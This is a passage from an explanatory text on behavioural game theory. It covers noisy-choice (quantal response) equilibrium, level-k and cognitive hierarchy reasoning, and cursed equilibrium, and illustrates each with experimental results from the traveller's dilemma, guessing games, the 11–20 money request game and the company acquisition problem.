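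The model also produces the own-payoff effect. If Row's prize doubles from 10 to 20 and λ stays at 5, the probability that Row plays Top rises from 70% to 77%. In the Nash equilibrium, it stays at 50%.

### Small mistakes in the traveller's dilemma

In matching pennies, noise moves Column's play part of the way from the Nash equilibrium towards an even split, and moves Row's play away from an even split. In other games, noise can move play almost as far from the equilibrium as the rules allow.

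The economist Kaushik Basu published the traveller's dilemma in 1994. An airline has lost two travellers' identical antiques and doesn't know what they were worth. Each traveller separately claims an amount within a fixed range. If the claims are equal, the airline pays each traveller that amount. If they differ, it pays both travellers the lower claim, plus a reward of R for the lower claimant and minus a penalty of R for the higher one.

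Suppose claims must be whole numbers of cents from 80 to 200, and R is more than one cent. If one traveller claims 200, the other does best to claim 199, giving up a cent to gain R. The best reply to 199 is 198, and so on down to 80. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 80, whether R is 5 cents or 80 cents.

Monica Capra, Jacob Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Charles Holt ran the game with this range in 1999, using several values of R and changing partners from round to round. With R at 50 or 80 cents, claims ended up close to 80. With R at 5 or 10 cents, they were close to 200, at the opposite end of the range from the equilibrium. In 2001, Goeree and Holt reported a version that people played only once, with claims from 180 to 300. When R was 180, about four in five subjects claimed the minimum. When R was 5, a similar share claimed the maximum.

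R matters to noisy players because it determines how much they lose by a mistake. A traveller who is certain that the other will claim 80 earns R less by claiming anything higher. Goeree and colleagues mention a precision of 0.12 for each cent of payoff, estimated from the 1999 data. At that precision and R = 80, the logit formula makes the traveller claim 80 about 99% of the time. At R = 5, each higher claim is about half as likely as 80, but there are 120 of them, so the traveller claims exactly 80 less than 2% of the time and claims about 140 on average.

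In what Crawford and colleagues call equilibrium plus noise, players make errors but weigh up their options as if everyone else played the Nash equilibrium exactly. In the traveller's dilemma, this model can raise claims above the minimum of 80, but not up to 200. In a quantal response equilibrium, players also expect the others' errors. If the other traveller is equally likely to claim any amount from 80 to 200, the best claim is about 190 when the penalty R is 5, and still 80 when R is 80. When the penalty is small, expecting high claims makes it worthwhile to claim more, which raises claims further.

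A fit to data from a single game is weak evidence for a model with an adjustable λ. A later experiment by Capra, Goeree, Gomez and Holt, which Goeree and colleagues describe, was a better test. Two sellers chose prices between 60 and 160. The lower-priced seller sold one unit, while the higher-priced seller had to match the lower price and sold only a fraction of a unit, 0.2 in one treatment and 0.8 in the other. Undercutting the rival is always profitable, so the only Nash equilibrium in both treatments is a price of 60.

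Average prices were about 68 when the higher-priced seller kept a fifth of a unit and 121 when it kept four fifths. The logit model, with its precision taken from the traveller's dilemma and nothing adjusted to the new data, predicted averages of 78 and 128. Both predictions are too high, but they separate the treatment in which play came close to the Nash equilibrium from the one in which it didn't.

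### Why larger groups find a volunteer

In the volunteer's dilemma, one person's effort is enough to benefit everyone in a group. A witness to an accident may hope that someone else will phone for help, and everyone loses if nobody does. In Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, each player receives 1 if at least one person volunteers and 0.2 if nobody does. Volunteering costs 0.2, so a volunteer always ends up with 0.8.

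Players who can't agree on whose turn it is must all use the same strategy, so the relevant Nash equilibrium is the one in which everyone volunteers with the same probability p. Players are willing to mix only if volunteering and waiting are worth the same. Waiting gains 0.2 if someone else volunteers and loses 0.6 if nobody does, so the chance that none of the others volunteers must be exactly one quarter:

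(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 1/4

where n is the size of the group. In a larger group each person volunteers less often, which is what one would expect. But the chance that nobody at all volunteers is one quarter multiplied by 1 − p, the chance that the remaining player also waits. As the group grows, p shrinks towards 0, so this chance rises towards one quarter. In equilibrium, adding people makes it more likely that no help comes.

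*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) reports an experiment in which subjects played for 20 rounds in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12. People volunteered less often in larger groups, but groups with no volunteer became steadily rarer as the size rose from 3 to 12. The Nash prediction is that they become more common.

The logit model with a single precision for all five sizes predicts this correctly. *Application* re-estimates λ from the same data at about 11, which gives the volunteer rates shown below. The chances of no volunteer are calculated from those rates.

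| Group size | Volunteer rate, Nash | Nobody volunteers, Nash | Volunteer rate, logit | Nobody volunteers, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% | 67% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% | 50% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 19% | 31% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 21% | 24% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 22% | 20% | 7% |

Someone who is sure that another person will volunteer loses only 0.2 by also volunteering. At λ = 11, a noisy player makes a mistake of that size about 10% of the time. The volunteer rate therefore never falls below about 10%, however large the group is, and a large enough group almost certainly contains at least one volunteer.

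Kopányi-Peuker tested much larger groups. In her experiment, 648 people each made a single decision in a group of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. The benefit was €10 and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. When it cost €5, 21% of the 103-person group volunteered. In the Nash equilibrium, each person volunteers with a probability below 1%, and there is about an even chance that nobody does. Every group of 15 or more had a volunteer, but only 67% of the three-person groups did at the lower cost and 41% at the higher. The evidence for the largest sizes is limited, because there was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost.

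These results don't show that the extra volunteers were making mistakes, because some may have enjoyed helping. Goeree and colleagues note that the variance in volunteer rates between people in the 2017 experiment was about ten times what chance would produce. If everyone had the same payoffs and made fresh random errors each round, the differences would largely average out over 20 rounds. Goeree, Holt and Smith therefore estimated versions of the model in which people differ in the satisfaction they get from volunteering, or in how much they dislike volunteering when someone else has done so. The single-λ model fits average behaviour well, but part of what it treats as noise is probably stable differences in what people want.

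### Can the theory fit any behaviour?

Haile and colleagues object that a good fit may mean very little. They proved that, with suitably chosen errors, a quantal response equilibrium can match any pattern of behaviour in a single game, as long as every action has some chance of being played. This holds even if the errors must average zero for every action.

In an example from Goeree and colleagues, one action has a payoff of 1 and another a payoff of 2. The error on the better action is always 0. The error on the worse action is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. The worse action therefore seems to be worth 3 in 90% of cases, and the player chooses it each time. Replacing 0.9 with another probability, and adjusting −18 to keep the average at zero, produces any other frequency.

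This construction depends on the two actions having different kinds of error. Applied work almost always assumes that errors are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that the error on each action is a separate draw from the same distribution. The theorem of Haile and colleagues requires only one half of this assumption to fail, so the errors can be independent but differently distributed, or identically distributed but linked to one another. Haile and colleagues accept that the full assumption restricts behaviour.

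In the prisoner's dilemma, errors drawn independently from the same distribution cannot raise cooperation to 50% or more, however large they are, if players care only about their own payoffs. Cooperating, like staying quiet in the earlier version of the game, always pays less than defecting, so a player cooperates only when the error for cooperating exceeds the error for defecting by more than the payoff gap. Each error is equally likely to be the larger, so this happens less than half the time.

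Russell Cooper and colleagues ran a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners in which mutual cooperation paid 8 each and mutual defection 3.5 each, while a lone defector got 10 and the other player nothing. In the second half of the session, subjects cooperated between 20% and 25% of the time. The logit model with λ = 0.4 gives 22%. But the model can match any cooperation rate between 0 and 50% with a suitable λ, so, as Goeree and colleagues acknowledge, one such treatment tests the theory only slightly.

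Matching pennies is a stricter test. Row must play Top more than half the time. Otherwise Left would be at least as good as Right for Column, who would play it at least half the time. Row would then prefer Top and play it more than half the time, which is a contradiction. Given that much Top, Column prefers Right and plays Left less than half the time. Row favours Top only if Column plays Left more than 10% of the time, so Column must play Left between 10% and 50% of the time. All i.i.d. versions of the theory therefore confine play to a fifth of the possible combinations of p and q, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

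The averages from McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's sessions, 64% Top and 23% Left, fall inside this region, but they don't fit the logit model with one precision for both players. A precision that makes Column play Left 23% of the time makes Row play Top about 88% of the time. Haile and colleagues report that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber responded by allowing Row and Column to have different precisions. In another study of matching pennies, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected i.i.d. errors on their own but could fit the data by adding risk aversion. Data can therefore contradict the theory with these assumptions, but each repair makes the next set of data easier to fit.

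Adding treatments makes the test stricter if the theorist holds the errors fixed across them. The volunteer's dilemma estimates used one λ for five group sizes, and the pricing predictions used a λ from a different game. Haile and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison but point out that researchers typically estimated a new λ for each treatment. They cite Camerer, Ho and Chong's finding that one error distribution did poorly across different games, and several studies in which the best-fitting λ changed as players gained experience. A theorist who lets λ vary freely can fit most averages, and so learns little from a good fit.

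Real errors may also not be i.i.d. Haile and colleagues suggest that they might be larger when payoffs are larger, or similar for actions that resemble each other. In 2005, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey answered by specifying how choices should respond to payoffs, without assuming a particular error distribution. They require that every action has some chance of being played and that probabilities change smoothly with payoffs. Raising one action's expected payoff, with the others unchanged, must make that action more likely. Within a game, a player must choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often. Haile and colleagues agree that these requirements have testable consequences, and the last one can be checked in any single game. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* narrows the predictions further by requiring certain symmetries across players and actions.

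The objection therefore shows that a close fit in one game doesn't support quantal response equilibrium in general. It doesn't apply if researchers assume i.i.d. errors, or impose the 2005 requirements, before looking at the data.

### Error-prone players with accurate beliefs

Crawford and colleagues raise a different objection, that if equilibrium reasoning is taxing, quantal response reasoning is "doubly taxing". In a Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, players have to solve each other's problems together. In a quantal response equilibrium, they must also allow for how often everyone errs, and the solution is a distribution of choices for each player. It is odd to suppose that people who can't reliably pick the better of two actions can work out exactly how often everyone else makes mistakes.

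Players who reason in steps reach the equilibrium in some cases but not others. In the pricing game, Goeree and colleagues start with a belief that the rival chooses any price at random, calculate the noisy response to it, use that response as the next belief, and repeat. The beliefs settle on the equilibrium after several rounds. In the running game, the same procedure settles at λ = 1, but at λ = 5 each step overshoots, and play swings back and forth around the equilibrium without reaching it.

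Defenders can reply that players don't need to calculate the equilibrium if they learn it. Someone who has seen many rounds knows roughly how often opponents choose each action, mistakes included, and only needs to respond to those frequencies. The pricing experiment is consistent with this. When the higher-priced seller sold only a fifth of a unit, the average price was 88 in the first round, well above the 78 the model predicts, and fell as sellers gained experience.

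Accepting this reply means no longer using the theory to explain first encounters. McKelvey and Palfrey had suggested using it there too, with λ rising as players learn. But Goeree and Holt later proposed keeping it for settled play. For new games they used a model in which players' guesses about each other become less certain with each further step of reasoning. Goeree and colleagues quote one experimenter as saying, "I like the QR but not the E." Crawford and colleagues report that the logit version often describes first encounters better than equilibrium plus noise, but does worse in some games, sometimes because the errors it predicts go in the wrong direction.

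Even experienced players may misjudge how error-prone others are. Goeree and colleagues describe extended models in which people hold different beliefs about one another's precision, and mention some evidence that people underestimate how sophisticated others are. A player who misjudges an opponent may lose money even when responding sensibly to what they expect that opponent to do.

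## What changes if players choose well but misjudge how others think?

In level-k models, each player chooses a best response to a simplified and usually wrong picture of the other players. Quantal response equilibrium instead gives players correct beliefs but allows them to choose badly.

Researchers use these models mainly for initial play, when nobody has yet seen what opponents do. A player starts from a naive guess about how others will act, represented by a level-0 player who is usually assumed to choose each action with equal probability. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. A level-k player therefore believes that everyone else reasons exactly one step less than they do.

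Players in this model can choose a move without solving a circular problem. A level-2 player works out what an opponent would do against a random player, then chooses the best response to that. Crawford and colleagues stress that level-0 players need not exist, since level 0 is only how level-1 players imagine their opponents. Estimates usually put the share of real level-0 players at or near zero, with most people at levels 1 and 2 and perhaps a few at level 3.

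Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson published early versions of the model in 1994 and 1995. Their subjects played 10 or 12 different games with three actions each, without learning the results as they went. In the 1994 analysis, 35 of 40 subjects clearly fitted one type. Eight were at level 1, nine played the equilibrium with errors, and 18 were at level 2, which meant best-responding to a noisy level 1. In 1995, with similar new data, they added a type that best-responds to an estimated mixture of level-1 and equilibrium players. Seventeen subjects fitted the new type, and only one was at level 2.

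Crawford and colleagues suspect that the new type fitted so well because it used numbers estimated from the same data. The answer can depend heavily on which types the researcher includes. When a game has only three actions, many ways of reasoning lead to the same choice.

### Matching pennies without mistakes

In the running game, a random level 0 leads to these choices.

| Level | Row's belief about Left | Row plays | Column's belief about Top | Column plays |
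|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Top | 50% | Either |
| 2 | 50% | Top | 100% | Right |
| 3 | 0% | Bottom | 100% | Right |

Top is the better action against a random Column, so a level-1 Row plays it. A level-1 Column expects 1.5 from either action, so we can assume it flips a coin. A level-2 Row therefore expects Left half the time and also plays Top. A level-2 Column expects Top and plays Right. A level-3 Row expects Right and switches to Bottom, while a level-3 Column still expects Top and plays Right.

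Crawford and colleagues use, as an illustration, a mixture of 50% level-1 players, 30% level-2 and 20% level-3. With this mixture, the model predicts that Row plays Top 80% of the time and Column plays Left 25% of the time. In McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's sessions, Row played Top 64% of the time and Column played Left 23% of the time, so the prediction is close for Column but too high for Row. Those sessions are an imperfect test, however, because they lasted many rounds and the model describes initial play.

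Models of noisy choice and level-k reasoning both predict that Row plays Top more often than in the Nash equilibrium, but for different reasons. A noisy Row responds to Column's actual mistakes, while a level-1 or level-2 Row wrongly believes that Column is equally likely to play Left or Right.

The two explanations also differ on how the size of the prize affects play. Without errors, the level-k prediction is the same for any prize above 2, because a level-1 Row already prefers Top and a level-3 Row still expects Right. That does not fit the own-payoff effect that Ochs found. Researchers who fit level-k models usually add payoff-sensitive errors at each level, which would produce some of this effect.

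Crawford and colleagues find similar reasoning in M. M. Kaye's novel *The Far Pavilions*. Ash is fleeing as winter approaches, and can ride north to the Himalayas or south to warmer country. His mentor advises him to ride north because the pursuers "will be sure you will go southward where the climate is kinder". A level-1 fugitive, who thinks the pursuers equally likely to go either way, would go south for the weather. Level-2 pursuers would follow him there, so the mentor's advice is the level-3 choice. Crawford and colleagues know of one plausible level-4 argument in fiction, in a spy novel, and of no character who reasons their way to an equilibrium.

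Level-k reasoning also accounts for behaviour in the traveller's dilemma. Level-1 players claim about 190 cents when the penalty is 5 cents, and 80 cents when the penalty is 80 cents. Each higher level claims one cent less in the first case and the same 80 cents in the second. Most subjects' claims roughly matched these predictions.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper contest in which entrants try to pick the faces that other entrants will find prettiest. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, studied a version with numbers. In groups of 15 to 18, each person wrote down a number from 0 to 100. The person whose number was closest to two thirds of the group's average won 20 German marks, about $13, and the others won nothing.

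Game theorists solve this game by elimination. The average can't exceed 100, so two thirds of it can't exceed 67. A number above 67 never does better than 67 and sometimes does worse, so a careful player rules it out. If everyone does this, the average can't exceed 67, and nobody should choose more than 44. The next limits are 30, 20 and 13, and the process ends only at 0. Everyone choosing 0 is also the only Nash equilibrium, because if the highest number were above 0, whoever chose it could improve their chances by going lower.

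Level-k players instead start from 50, the average of random choices. A level 1 player chooses two thirds of that, about 33. A level 2 player expects the others to choose 33 and so chooses 22, and a level 3 player chooses 15.

Nagel ran four sessions of this game with 67 people in total. In the first round, before anyone had seen a result, the average was 37 and nobody chose 0. About one in ten chose a number above 67. Almost half the choices lay between 30 and 37 or between 20 and 25, around the first two steps, with few in the gap between them. No more than a tenth had gone three steps or further. (Guesses fell in later rounds.)

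The winning target was about 25. Someone who had worked out the equilibrium and chosen 0 would have lost, while people whose choices were near level 2 did well.

Nagel also ran the game with one half, where the first two steps are 25 and 13, and with four thirds, where they are 67 and 89. Choices again clustered near the steps. No number is dominated in the four-thirds game, so people can't have reached those choices by eliminating dominated ones. Crawford and colleagues report similar peaks among more than 7,500 readers who entered a two-thirds contest through three publications, including the *Financial Times*. They argue that neither random errors around the equilibrium nor a quantal response equilibrium would produce separate peaks like these under any reasonable assumption about the errors.

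### Allowing for a mixture of levels

A level-3 player in Nagel's game is sure that everyone else will choose 22, which is an odd thing to be sure of. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let each player expect a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players who reason k steps follows a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

Here τ is the average number of steps and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The share of players at level k is τ/k times the share at level k − 1. With τ = 1.5, there are half as many players at level 3 as at level 2. Camerer and colleagues justify this decline by the growing load on working memory, since each step also requires all the earlier calculations.

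Players know the relative sizes of the levels below their own but don't realise that anyone else thinks as far as they do. With τ = 1.5, a level-2 player believes that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. In the two-thirds game, this player expects an average guess of 40 (40% of 50 plus 60% of 33) and guesses two-thirds of that, 27. The other guesses are calculated the same way.

| Level | Share of players (τ = 1.5) | Guess, level-k | Guess, cognitive hierarchy |
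|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | random | random |
| 1 | 33% | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 25% | 22 | 27 |
| 3 | 13% | 15 | 24 |
| 4 | 5% | 10 | 23 |

In the level-k model, once players reason past the level at which most people stop, their beliefs about others become less accurate with each further step. In the cognitive hierarchy model, each extra step brings a player's beliefs closer to the actual mix of levels among players. Each step also changes their behaviour less than the one before, so it makes sense to stop early.

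In the running game, a level-3 Row in the level-k model is certain that Column will play Right, so Row plays Bottom. In the cognitive-hierarchy model (again with τ = 1.5), a level-3 Row gives Left a 34% chance and plays Top, as do all higher-level Rows. Across all levels of this model, Row plays Top 89% of the time and Column plays Left 28% of the time, so it overstates how often Row plays Top even more than the level-k mixture does.

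Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for 24 samples of people playing guessing games. The mean was 1.61 and the median 1.30, but the estimates ranged from 0 to 4.9. They were close to 1 for chief executives and 80-year-olds, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. In 60 games of other kinds, the median was 1.55, and half of the estimates lay between about 1 and 2.2. Camerer and colleagues suggest using 1.5 to predict play in new games.

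The model also makes predictions in games where equilibrium theory allows several outcomes. Suppose each member of a group chooses High or Low. Low pays x, an amount between 0 and 1, whatever the others do. High pays 1 if everyone chooses it and otherwise nothing. Everyone choosing High and everyone choosing Low are both equilibria. In a pair, a level-1 player thinks there is an even chance that the other will choose High, and so chooses High if x is below 1/2. In a group of three, the chance that both others choose High is only 1/4, so a level-1 player chooses High only if x is below 1/4. Higher-level players make the same choice as level-1 players. If x is 0.4, the model therefore predicts that most pairs will reach the better outcome and most groups of three will not. Experimenters have found that larger groups get stuck on the worse outcome more often.

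### Sixteen different guessing games

We can learn little from one guess about how a person reasoned. Someone who chooses 22 in Nagel's game may be at level 2, or may have ruled out numbers above 67, assumed that the others would choose at random from the rest, and taken two thirds of the average, 33. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, designed an experiment to tell such rules apart. Their 88 main subjects each played 16 guessing games, with a new partner each time and without being told the results.

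In these games, each of two players has a target and a range of allowed guesses, and earns more the closer their guess is to their own target times the other's guess. Suppose one player has a target of 0.7 and a range of 300 to 500, and the partner has a target of 1.5 and a range of 100 to 900. A level 1 player expects the partner to guess 500 on average, the middle of the partner's range, and so guesses 350. A level 2 player expects a level 1 partner, who would guess 1.5 × 400 = 600, and so guesses 420. A level 3 player guesses about 368. The equilibrium guess is 500, which takes 22 rounds of elimination to reach. Because the targets and ranges change from game to game, each rule produces a different sequence of guesses over the 16 games, which helps identify the rule a player is following.

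Of the 88 subjects, 43 guessed within half a point of what a single rule prescribes in at least 7 of the 16 games. Twenty were at level 1, twelve at level 2 and three at level 3, and eight followed the equilibrium. The guesses could take hundreds of different values in each game, so a subject would be very unlikely to match a rule this often by luck. Costa-Gomes and Crawford argue that the 35 level-k subjects understood the games and tried to earn as much as they could, since someone who was confused or altruistic would not match a rule so closely. They conclude that these subjects were wrong only in their beliefs about their partners.

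The other 45 subjects are harder to interpret. To check whether these subjects were following a rule nobody had thought of, Costa-Gomes and Crawford treated each subject's 16 guesses as a possible rule and looked for groups of subjects who matched one another, but found hardly any. After they also considered which targets and limits each subject looked up on the screen, 33 of the 88 remained unclassified. Levels 1 to 3 therefore describe half of the subjects well, and many of the rest followed no detectable rule.

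The experiment gave little evidence that people reason by elimination. In a separate treatment, the experimenters trained 19 people to eliminate dominated guesses and paid them for doing so. Although all 19 had passed a test on the method, seven ended up making level-2 guesses. The information subjects looked up also fitted the level-k model better than the cognitive hierarchy model, which requires more information.

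### Asking for one shekel less

In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) wanted a game so simple that difficult arithmetic could not explain any failure to reason further. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels.

The naive choice is 20. A level 1 player undercuts it with 19, a level 2 player chooses 18 and a level 3 player chooses 17. These choices remain best even with some doubt about the opponent. For example, 18 is still best for a player who thinks the opponent is more than 52.5% likely to choose 19. In the Nash equilibrium, players randomise so that each request from 15 to 20 earns 20 on average. Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory.

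| Request | Level | Nash equilibrium | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 0% | 13% |

After choosing, the students wrote down their reasons. Nearly all of those who had picked 17, 18 or 19 described undercutting step by step, while those who chose lower numbers often said they had guessed. Only one student described a fourth step. No student mentioned the mixture of lower levels that the cognitive hierarchy would suggest, although one who expected a few 20s among mostly 19s might not have bothered to say so.

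Arad and Rubinstein also tried a variant that made 20 a more attractive starting point, but people still did not reason any further. Lindner and Sutter's *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game* found equally shallow reasoning even when people played the game repeatedly, though their choices came closer to equilibrium under time pressure.

### Who decides what level 0 does?

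The predictions of a level-k model depend on how level 0 is assumed to play, and the modeller chooses that assumption. In most games modellers assume that level 0 chooses at random, but in the money request game they assume it asks for 20. In games with messages they may assume it tells the truth, and when one option stands out, they may assume it favours that option. A modeller who chooses level 0 after seeing the data can make the model fit a wide range of results.

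Arad and Rubinstein cite a game in which one player hides something in one of several places and the other looks for it. With the starting point Crawford and Iriberri chose, the best-fitting model put many people at levels 3 and 4. But when Stefan Penczynski studied the arguments players gave each other in the same game, he found that the players had no common starting point and that few took more than two steps of reasoning.

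Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2018) made the money request game a harder test of level-k reasoning by placing the amounts in a row of boxes and giving the bonus to the player who chose the box just to the left of the opponent's. In one version the boxes showed, from left to right, 19, 18, 17 and so on down to 11, then 20. If level 0 chooses 20, level 1 should choose 11, level 2 should choose 12, and only level 9 should choose 19. Yet most people chose 19 or 20. They explained this by noise in players' choices, which players also expected from one another.

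Defenders can answer that researchers can measure level 0 instead of guessing it. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, used a method devised by Burchardi and Penczynski. Two team-mates share their winnings. Before the team decides, each sends the other a suggested choice and one message arguing for it. The message is the only way to influence the other person, so each has an incentive to explain their reasoning. Research assistants then read the messages and judged where each person's reasoning had started and how many steps it contained.

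The usual assumption that naive players choose an average of 50 holds up fairly well in the two-thirds guessing game. Subjects who showed no strategic reasoning chose 50 on average. Of the 72 subjects, 35 revealed what they expected from naive players, and their expectations averaged 58.

In the rearranged money request game, only 12 of the 31 subjects who reasoned naively suggested 20, and 8 suggested 19. The best response to the choices of these 31 is 19, so 19 could be a level-1 choice instead of a level-9 one. But this only partly defends the level-k model, because 13 of the 21 subjects who stated a belief about naive players expected them all to choose 20, and a level-1 player with that belief should choose 11. Also, 34 of the 47 people who chose 19 or 20 mentioned wanting a safe payoff, so many of them may have taken the money without trying to outguess anyone.

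### Does a person have a level?

If levels describe how deeply people think, someone who reaches level 2 in one game should reach a similar level in the next. The evidence for this is weak. Many people were consistent in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's experiment, but all 16 games were of the same kind. Crawford and colleagues report that Sotiris Georganas and colleagues found only moderate correlations between people's levels in guessing games and in a new kind of undercutting game. Crawford's group suspects that simpler instructions and the lack of a comprehension test lowered the correlation. Burchardi and Penczynski found weak correlations between people's levels in two very different games.

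Wang and colleagues compared the same people's behaviour in the two-thirds game and the rearranged money request game. The correlation between people's levels in the two games was −0.02 when the levels were inferred from choices alone. It was about 0.26 when they were inferred from the messages, or 0.27 if the assistants interpreted the messages more generously, though neither of these quite reaches the usual 5% standard of statistical significance. Wang and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found levels unstable partly because they made the wrong assumptions about level 0 and so assigned people to the wrong levels. That seems plausible, but even with a correlation of 0.27, a person's level in one game is a weak guide to their level in the other.

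An economist who wants to predict how a crowd will behave needs only the share of players at each level to stay roughly the same from game to game, even if individuals switch levels. Crawford and colleagues find those shares fairly stable across settings, though they warn that most of the evidence comes from one class of games at a time.

### Unable to think further, or seeing no reason to?

A player may stop at level 2 because a third step of reasoning is too hard, or because they doubt that others will take a second step. Crawford and colleagues think that doubt about others is the main reason, but in 2012 they called the evidence "not yet conclusive".

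Game theorists, who can solve the guessing game, support this view. In a sample of 136 listed by Camerer and colleagues, the most common guess was 0 but the average was 19. Most of those who guessed above 0 presumably expected others to do the same.

But the two-person version of the game shows that ability matters too. With two players, two thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number, so guessing 0 can't lose and beliefs about the opponent are irrelevant. Yet 24 students at Pasadena City College guessed 54 on average, and their most common guess was 50. Among 24 students at the California Institute of Technology, the average was 22 and the most common guess was 0.

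Terri Kneeland's 2015 experiment, the source of the 93% and 71% figures given earlier, measures how far people rely on one another's rationality. Four players form a ring, and each player's payoff depends on their own action and the next player's. The fourth player has an action that is best whatever anyone else does. The experiment used two games that differ only in which action this is. A third player who trusts the fourth to maximise should respond to the change. The second player should respond only if they also trust the third to respond, and the first player needs one more layer of trust. About 44% of subjects maximised and had two layers of trust in others' rationality, and 22% had three. The design doesn't depend on any assumption about level 0, but it can't show whether a player who ignores the change distrusts the others or has failed to work out what the change means.

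Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta (2016) tried to separate these causes. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) describes their model as similar to level-k, except that it separates a player's own limits from their beliefs about the opponent's reasoning. In the model, people stop thinking when another step takes more effort than it seems worth. Someone who can manage four steps but expects the opponent to take only one will play at level 2, just like someone who can manage only two. Alaoui and Penta tested this by varying the size of the bonus in the money request game and what subjects knew about their opponents. Both changes affected subjects' choices. A person's observed level is therefore at best a lower limit on how far they could reason.

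Studies of ability suggest the same conclusion as the two-person guessing game. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) asked subjects in a repeated prisoner's dilemma for their full strategies and their beliefs about other people's strategies. They classified a substantial fraction of subjects as level 1 or level 2, and found that cognitive ability and experience both predicted higher levels. Some of a clever player's advantage might come from better predicting what others will do.

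Experimenters can remove subjects' doubts about their opponents by having them play against computers whose level they know. According to Wang and colleagues, a 2025 study by Wei James Chen, Meng-Jhang Fong and Po-Hsuan Lin did this and found that people's levels were more stable across games against computers than against humans. So people's levels probably shift from game to game partly because their beliefs about their opponents change.

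## Can wrong beliefs about others last?

Level-k models describe how people play a game for the first time. Practice may remove their false beliefs, since anyone who keeps losing money has a reason to think again, but this depends on what players see and how they interpret it. Economists have described several steady states in which everyone best-responds to partly false beliefs that nothing in their experience corrects.

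### Buying a company from someone who knows its value

William Samuelson and Max Bazerman published the standard example in 1985. A buyer makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer for a company. The owner knows the company is worth v to them. The buyer knows only that v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that the company would be worth 1.5v to the buyer.

Every company is worth more to the buyer than to its owner, so a trade could always benefit both. But an owner accepts a bid of b only if the company is worth less than b to them. The companies the buyer gets are therefore worth b/2 on average to their owners and 0.75b to the buyer, who pays b. The buyer loses a quarter of any bid on an average purchase, so the best bid is 0.

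Most of Samuelson and Bazerman's subjects bid between 50 and 75. The average company is worth 50 to its owner and 75 to the buyer, so a bid of 60 seems to leave both with a profit. Bidders who reason this way overlook that an owner will accept 60 only if the company is worth less than 60 to them.

Practice hardly helped subjects in a 1991 experiment by Ball, Bazerman and Carroll. They played 20 times and were told their payoff after each round, but the average bid fell only from 57 to 55. A buyer who bids 57 loses about 8 a round on average, but 20 rounds may be too few to notice this, because 43% of rounds end without a sale and a third of purchases make a profit.

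### Cursed equilibrium

Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, built this mistake into an equilibrium. Their players know how often others choose each action, but underestimate how much those choices depend on what the others know. Let s(c | t) be the probability that an opponent with information t plays c, and let s̄(c) be the average of these probabilities over everything the opponent might know. A cursed player believes that an opponent with information t plays c with probability

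b(c | t) = χ s̄(c) + (1 − χ) s(c | t)

and best-responds to that belief. The number χ, between 0 and 1, measures the mistake. At χ = 0 the player understands the link between information and action perfectly, and the result is an ordinary equilibrium. A fully cursed player, with χ = 1, ignores the link altogether. For any χ, the player is right about how often the opponent plays c overall.

In the company problem, owners accept a bid of b with probability b/100. A fully cursed buyer thinks good and bad companies are equally likely to be for sale at that price, so expects a profit of (b/100)(75 − b), which is highest at b = 37.5. A buyer who bids 37.5 actually gets a company 37.5% of the time and loses an average of 9.4 per purchase, or about 3.5 a round.

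A partly cursed buyer expects a profit of

(b/100)[75χ + 0.75b(1 − χ) − b]

which is highest at b = 75χ/(0.5 + 1.5χ). Even a mild curse leads to large bids. The buyer bids about 19 if χ is 0.2, and 30 if χ is 0.5. But no value of χ produces the bids of 50 or more that most subjects made, so they must have been making some other mistake as well.

In 1994, Charles Holt and Roger Sherman tested whether people simply like to bid high. They changed the range of company values and had a computer play the owner. When every company is worth between 0.50 and 1.00 to its owner, the best bid is 1.00, which buys all of them. A cursed buyer bids too little here because they don't realise that a higher bid attracts better companies.

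| Value to the owner | Best bid | Fully cursed bid | Average bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 to 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.56 | 3.78 |
| 1.00 to 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| 0.50 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Subjects overbid and underbid where the theory predicts they will, though again by slightly more than full cursedness predicts.

Cursedness changes nothing when other players' information does not affect a player's own payoff. In the running example of matching pennies, nobody has private information, so a cursed equilibrium is the same as the Nash equilibrium.

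### The winner's curse in auctions

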